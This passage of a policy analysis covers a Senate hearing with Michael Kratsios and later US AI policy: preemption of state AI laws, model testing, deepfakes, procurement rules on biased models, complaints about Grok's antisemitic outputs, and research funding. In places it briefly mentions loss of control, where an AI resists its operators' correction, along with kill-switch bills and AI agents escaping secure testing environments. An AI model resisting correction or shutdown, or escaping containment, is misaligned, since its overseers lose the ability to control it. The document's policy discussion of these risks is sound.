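John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, treated the state laws as a source of ideas for a national one. He suggested that a federal law could require regular assessments of a model's risks, ensure that users are told what a model can do, protect certain kinds of training data, and support standards for detecting AI-generated content. He asked whether these principles could form the basis of a law that would "apply evenly across states".

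Kratsios preferred rules that were "use case and sector specific, not broad and sweeping". He said a medical diagnostic tool and a self-driving car need different rules, and that the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation already have experience writing them. He thought a single AI law would mean following the European Union, where he said the results for innovators had been "pretty sad". Hickenlooper replied that some needs were general, such as helping the public recognise AI-generated content. Kratsios agreed that research on identifying such content deserved funding, but he did not endorse a requirement to label it.

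Senators from both parties wanted a general law. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate Republican leader, asked in writing whether Congress must establish "basic rules of the road" like those in a bill he had written with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Kratsios answered that he looked forward to working on any legislation that promoted American leadership in AI.

Kratsios therefore wanted Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with a general federal law. This looks inconsistent, because he relied on federal regulators instead, and some state laws cover subjects that have no strong federal regulator. For example, the states do most insurance regulation. His preference for specific rules also doesn't settle who should write them, since state laws can be very specific, as Michigan's ban on sexual exploitation with AI is.

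A defender of preemption could answer that it need not leave a gap. Congress could override only the laws written specially for AI, and states could go on enforcing their general laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination. Cruz made part of this argument when he said that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". Choosing not to regulate can also be a national policy. In 1998 Congress stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access because it wanted the internet to grow.

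This answer makes the position consistent, but it depends on general laws being good enough. Those laws work best when a victim knows what happened, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Colorado's new law requires the employer to disclose this, and preemption would remove that protection unless a federal rule replaced it.

### The December 2025 order

Congress did not act on Kratsios's request that autumn. It left preemption out of the annual defence bill, and the administration turned to executive action, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order on state AI laws, with Cruz beside him.

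The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers Peters's first question more clearly than Kratsios did. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to consult four White House officials and publish a list of "onerous" state laws. One of the four is the President's assistant for science and technology, a post Kratsios holds along with his job at OSTP, so he would be consulted on the decision he had left to the cabinet secretaries.

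States on the list would lose access, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to federal broadband programme money for purposes other than building networks. Agencies would also review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state to have no conflicting AI law, or to promise not to enforce one while it received the grant.

These conditions go further than the Action Plan's. The plan covered state rules that made a grant less effective, whereas the order applies to laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, whether or not they affect the grant. That could be a weakness in court, because grant conditions must relate to the purpose of the money. The order directs the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, probably to show that the two are related.

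Michigan still has no firm answer on whether the order affects its ban on sexual deepfakes. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The ban does not obviously do either, but the secretary may list other laws too. The order exempts state child safety laws from the bill that Kratsios and the White House adviser on AI would draft for Congress, but not from the order's provisions on grants and lawsuits.

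States can still pass and enforce AI laws under Trump's executive order, which itself calls for Congress to pass a preempting statute. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) incorrectly describes the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI regulations.

The order also misdescribes the Colorado act. It warns that the act might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, but it omits the word "unlawful", which comes just before that phrase in the act. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a further federal proposal against state AI laws in July 2026 still singled out the 2024 act, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

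### The lawsuits

The order also set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. One argument the order suggests is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce in other states, which matches Kratsios's request for a "clear application of interstate commerce principles". The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

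A case in Minnesota is closer to Peters's example. The state banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate parts to their pictures, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The administration had not threatened Minnesota's grants, but it had opposed a state law against sexual deepfakes, which Kratsios had given no sign of wanting to do.

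The judge refused on 4 September to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm, and xAI appealed. He also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He left the First Amendment question for later.

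### New state laws and a new Congress

Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that six months after the order, the states were legislating on AI more than before. Lawmakers had moved from sweeping bills, some of which governors had vetoed, to narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and AI in the workplace. In October 2026, for example, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

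California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

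These laws are a fairly mild patchwork so far. A developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford the lawyers Kratsios had in mind. His argument would be stronger if more states added costly or incompatible requirements.

Some members of Congress have looked for a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a national framework that would allow preemption of state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The time limit, much shorter than the ten years Cruz had sought in 2025, would oblige Congress to return to the subject. Plans put forward in the House in November would instead keep state laws stronger than the federal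 standard. That would answer Blackburn's objection but not Kratsios's, since companies would still face different rules in different states.

The midterm elections that month strengthened the states' position. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Cruz will then lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Democrats could offer him some preemption in return for firm national rules, but they have less reason to hurry than he does. The New York and Illinois laws and Colorado's new duties are due to take effect at the start of January, just before the new Congress meets.

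## Model safety, biased models and research funding

Many of the state laws that Kratsios wanted Congress to override were meant to make AI safer. Senators at the hearing also wanted safer AI, but their concerns differed. Hickenlooper asked about reliable testing, Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and chatbots, and senators of both parties asked about bias in models the government buys.

No senator asked about loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system could act against its operators' wishes and resist correction. Klobuchar came closest when she quoted the columnist David Brooks, who could not tell whether AI was leading to heaven or hell, but she then discussed fraud, creative work and democracy. Blunt Rochester asked about biosecurity. Kratsios replied that federal agencies could already test language models for some biosecurity risks, then discussed how AI could help biology.

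The Action Plan covered model safety in more detail than the senators did. It has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gives a particular answer, while control research looks for ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set. Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when someone tries to trick it. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also recommends that CAISI work with developers to test the most advanced models for national security risks.

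LawAI, a legal research institute, said each of the plan's recommendations on interpretability seemed useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described a call for "major investment" in this research as being at the heart of the plan. That overstates the plan's commitment, since the research is one heading out of thirty and the plan could not provide any money. Kratsios later told Hickenlooper in writing that OSTP and the White House budget office had made the same research a priority for fiscal year 2027. Agencies would follow that advice when drafting their budgets, but Congress would decide what to fund.

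### How to test a model

Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, had introduced the VET Act, which would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for independent testing of AI models. Hickenlooper did not want companies "grading their own homework", and he asked Kratsios how advanced model evaluation was.

"I think it is certainly not advanced enough," Kratsios answered, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. He said most people jump to what to evaluate, when how to evaluate it is more important. His first priority for NIST was metrology, the science of measurement. Once NIST had worked out sound methods, any agency or industry could use them for its own tests.

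Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about drug doses. It must still decide whether doctors or worried patients should word the questions, how often to repeat each one, and who marks the answers. It also needs to know whether the chatbot saw the same questions during training. Two testers who made different choices might give the same chatbot scores of 95 and 80 percent, and the hospital would have no good way to tell which score to trust.

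Kratsios was right that this work is necessary, but the need for it would be a poor reason to delay testing. If the chatbot recommends a lethal dose even once, the hospital has learned something important, whatever the exact failure rate. Measuring only the model, however well, would not be enough either. Premier, the hospital purchasing company, warned the subcommittee about "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, especially when they are rushed. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time could still do harm if nurses stop checking its answers.

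Cantwell wanted Congress to write CAISI into law so that it could develop voluntary standards and testbeds for the national security risks of advanced models. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Without a statute, a later administration could rename it again or close it. In his written reply, Kratsios discussed testbeds for farming, transport and healthcare but did not commit to a law for CAISI. In 2026, Young introduced a bill to write CAISI into law, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

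### Deepfakes and chatbots

Klobuchar, who is not a member of the subcommittee, asked the last questions. She and Cruz had written the Take It Down Act, which gives social media platforms 48 hours to remove the sexual images and deepfakes it covers. She also wanted protection from other deepfakes. Someone had recently made one of her, and many people believed it. One platform removed it and another labelled it as AI-generated. X did neither, and the deepfake got more than a million views.

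She asked Kratsios whether the law should protect people from AI copies of their likeness, as the NO FAKES Act would. She had introduced that bill with Blackburn, Tillis and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. Kratsios said that he "directionally generally" agreed and that both branches should look at the problem, but he did not endorse the bill. He said the Take It Down Act was clearly on the right side of the line, which suggests he was less sure about deepfakes that are not sexual.

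It is hard to decide which deepfakes platforms should have to remove, because some are parody, which the First Amendment protects. Klobuchar proposed requiring platforms to remove deepfakes where the Constitution allows it and to label others as digitally altered. A label would let parody stay online, but it would not help much if viewers ignored it or someone reposted the video without it.

Hickenlooper asked in writing when technical standards for identifying AI-generated content would be feasible. Kratsios gave no date but cited the Action Plan's proposals for courts, including guidance on deepfakes as evidence and a voluntary NIST benchmark for forensic tools. Those could help a judge decide whether a video is genuine, but they would not have made X remove the deepfake of Klobuchar.

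Klobuchar described testimony from the day before, in which two whistleblowers accused Meta of suppressing and deleting safety research, including research on young users. She asked Kratsios to commit to working on harms from chatbots. He said he would "very much like to work" with senators on many of these issues, then described the White House task force on AI education, which teaches children where AI works and where it doesn't. Such lessons may make children more careful, but they leave children responsible for protecting themselves and don't change the chatbots. Kratsios gave Baldwin a similar answer about AI-enabled scams. He wrote that existing fraud laws apply and that OSTP would help young people understand AI, although Baldwin had asked about Americans in general.

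Klobuchar got one clear commitment from Kratsios. She asked him to work on her joint bill with Thune, which covers some of the riskier uses of AI outside defence, and he said he was "happy to work on that".

### Schmitt's test and the complaints about Grok

The argument about bias concerned Trump's July order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the large language models that the government buys, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to be truth-seeking and neutral.

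Schmitt thought the popular models leaned left. In the hour before he spoke, his staff had asked ChatGPT a series of questions and told it to answer only yes or no. It answered that gender-affirming care was safe, that masks were effective at preventing the spread of COVID-19, that the virus was not made in a laboratory, and that God was not real. Schmitt blamed the models' training sources, particularly Wikipedia, and asked whether the government should require disclosure or audits.

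His test is weak evidence of political bias. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but the instructions prevented the model from giving a careful answer that said so. A better test would ask the model matching questions about each party or each side of a dispute many times and compare the answers. Blunt Rochester, who spoke next, said ChatGPT had made mistakes about her too. Her concern was whether a model was "smart or dumb", not whether it was "woke or sleepy".

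Three Democrats complained about Grok, xAI's model. Peters said Grok consistently produced racist and antisemitic content, yet agencies including the Pentagon had bought it. He asked whether such content was acceptable because it was not "woke". Kratsios replied that the administration took accuracy seriously "no matter what type of bias" was involved.

Rosen had led a bipartisan letter to xAI about Grok's antisemitic outputs and said the company had answered none of its questions. She cited a Wired report that the White House had pressed the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to approve Grok. When she asked Kratsios to make sure that agencies did not use AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories, he promised to carry out the executive order. When she pressed him, he conceded that her examples "obviously aren't true seeking and accurate", so by his own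 account they failed the government's test. He did not promise that any agency would stop using Grok.

Markey quoted Grok's post that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked whether this disqualified the company. Kratsios said that models that failed the standard would face the restrictions, but that the budget office had not yet finished defining it. Markey gave the post too much weight by calling it an admission, because a chatbot's statements about its own training are unreliable and may simply repeat what people have written online. The antisemitic posts were better evidence, since anyone could read and judge them.

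Markey also called the order "extortion" because its vague terms could let officials push companies toward conservative views. The government may normally decide what it buys, but Kratsios had told Schmitt that federal contracts gave the administration "a lot of leverage" over developers and could help give the public accurate models. The order was therefore meant to affect models well beyond the government's own, which makes its vagueness more serious.

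### What the standard required and what agencies bought

On 11 December 2025, the budget office published its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in which its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

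That exception matters for Markey's question because a company that told users about its model's political slant might satisfy the neutrality principle, provided the model was still truthful.

Every seller has to provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, materials for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that thinks it needs more information may also ask for the results of bias tests, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* was not quite right to report that companies would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias. Agencies may also ask about any changes a developer has made to comply with non-federal regulations, including state AI laws.

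Vought did not prescribe a particular test or a passing score, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model's neutrality. Kratsios had told Hickenlooper that nobody yet knew how to evaluate models properly, and the guidance leaves agencies with the same difficulty.

Kratsios had described the consequences of selling the government an inaccurate model as "pretty harsh". The guidance lets an agency cancel a contract when the seller refuses to correct a problem. That is reasonable, because every language model makes mistakes, but it means a company may keep its contract even after a serious failure if it is willing to correct the problem.

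The rules were looser for existing contracts, which agencies should change "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. In March 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) called this a "massive loophole" because most of the large developers already had contracts. xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. Without an amendment, agencies could keep using Grok on the old terms until about March 2027.

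Hickok found that the administration had still not imposed any of the consequences Kratsios described, and that Grok's use was expanding. Grok was available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform used by more than three million military and civilian staff. Hickok's organisation had joined a campaign against buying Grok, so she is not a neutral observer, but some of the evidence is easy to check. For instance, the document xAI published about Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". The guidance requires such a document but does not specify what it must cover.

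Hickok also objected that complaints about bad answers would go to the company that made the model. The objection is only partly fair, because agencies must set up their own process for staff to report violations, though the public has no equivalent. The guidance does not bind national security systems, so some of the Pentagon's uses may fall outside it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May, gives contracting officers mandatory instructions for applying the guidance. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

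### The research cuts

Baldwin opened by saying that the administration had cancelled over $800 million in NSF grants and $8.9 billion in research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). She argued that it made no sense to promote American AI while "cutting the legs out from under our researchers".

The cancellations were large, but the totals she gave are uncertain. She did not say where the figures came from or whether they counted the full value of each grant. A laboratory loses only the unspent part, which can be much smaller. Courts had also restored some cancelled grants by the time she spoke, including NSF grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court let the NIH go ahead with many of its cancellations while the litigation continued.

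Cantwell asked in writing how the cuts would affect American competitiveness in AI. Kratsios answered that the administration had refocused research on national priorities and that the President's fiscal year 2026 budget proposal "preserved funding for programs such as AI and quantum". He added that the budget bill signed in July included $150 million for the Energy Department's laboratories to prepare scientific data for AI.

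His statement about the proposal was accurate, but it left out the rest of the request. The President asked Congress to cut the NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the NIH by roughly 40 percent, while holding the NSF's AI and quantum research at existing levels. The NSF's budget for science education would have fallen by about three quarters. $150 million is very little compared with a cut of some $5 billion at the NSF alone. The Partnership for AI Infrastructure, a coalition of technology companies that supported the Action Plan, told the subcommittee that the bill's $515 million for AI was only a "down payment".

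Congress rejected most of the request. In early 2026 it gave the NSF $8.75 billion, a small cut, and the NIH about $48.7 billion, a small increase. This addressed much of the worry about future budgets but did not restore the cancelled grants. An agency can receive its full budget and still end one researcher's project to pay for another's.

Fully protecting the AI programmes' funding would not have met Baldwin's concern, because AI draws on mathematics, statistics and neuroscience, and grants in those fields may not count as AI research. Grants also pay for graduate students, some of whom later work at AI companies. When Moreno asked what the government was doing to develop the best researchers, Kratsios talked about training tradespeople to build data centres. The country may need both groups, but tradespeople cannot do the researchers' work.

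The best argument for Kratsios's position is that a government has limited money and should spend it on the research that matters most. But it is hard to predict which research that will be. When Cantwell asked about the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own and license inventions from federally funded research, Kratsios himself wrote that basic research is critical to technological revolutions "which may occur decades in the future".

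She asked because of reports that the commerce secretary wanted the government to take half of universities' revenue from such inventions. At the hearing, Kratsios had told her that he did not know of the remarks and that OSTP was a "fierce advocate" for basic research. In writing, he supported incentives to bring research to market but did not say whether he would keep the Bayh-Dole arrangement as it is.

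### Safety policy in 2026

The risk that senators had overlooked became a political issue the following year. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets leading AI companies voluntarily share with the government models that have advanced hacking abilities. Newsday reported that he had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version, and that he told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, the order also sets up a "clearinghouse" in which agencies and companies look for software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them.

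By September, AI companies themselves were giving dire warnings about the national security risks of their most advanced models. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could "self-police". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several competing proposals, none with enough support to pass:

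- Thune and Klobuchar were still working on their bill, now with Cruz, but had not released its text.
- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.
- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a House bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

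Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill for a kill switch that companies would control. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. The most important difference between the two kill-switch bills is who controls the switch. A company-controlled switch is useful if a model malfunctions and the company wants to stop it, but not if the company decides to keep the model running.

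On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits go further than self-policing if companies act on the results, but because the accord is voluntary, the government has little power over a company that ignores them.

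Cantwell proposed mandatory rules a week later. Her principles, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST set standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm and would bar developers from releasing such a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The dangers she listed include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape from secure testing environments.

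This is a much larger role for NIST than in Cantwell's question about CAISI, where she asked only for voluntary standards. It also makes Kratsios's point about measurement more important. An unreliable test does limited damage when the standard is voluntary, but under Cantwell's plan it could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Her framework calls for continuous testing and regular updates to the standards, which would help correct such errors but could not prevent all of them.

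The framework was not yet a bill. An aide told Roll Call that penalties were still to be worked out and might be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations, but Roll Call noted that she might return as the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate, which they did in November. Cruz had said he wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, which leaves some room for agreement on outside testing. But he also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and Cantwell opposed overriding those laws with a weak federal standard.
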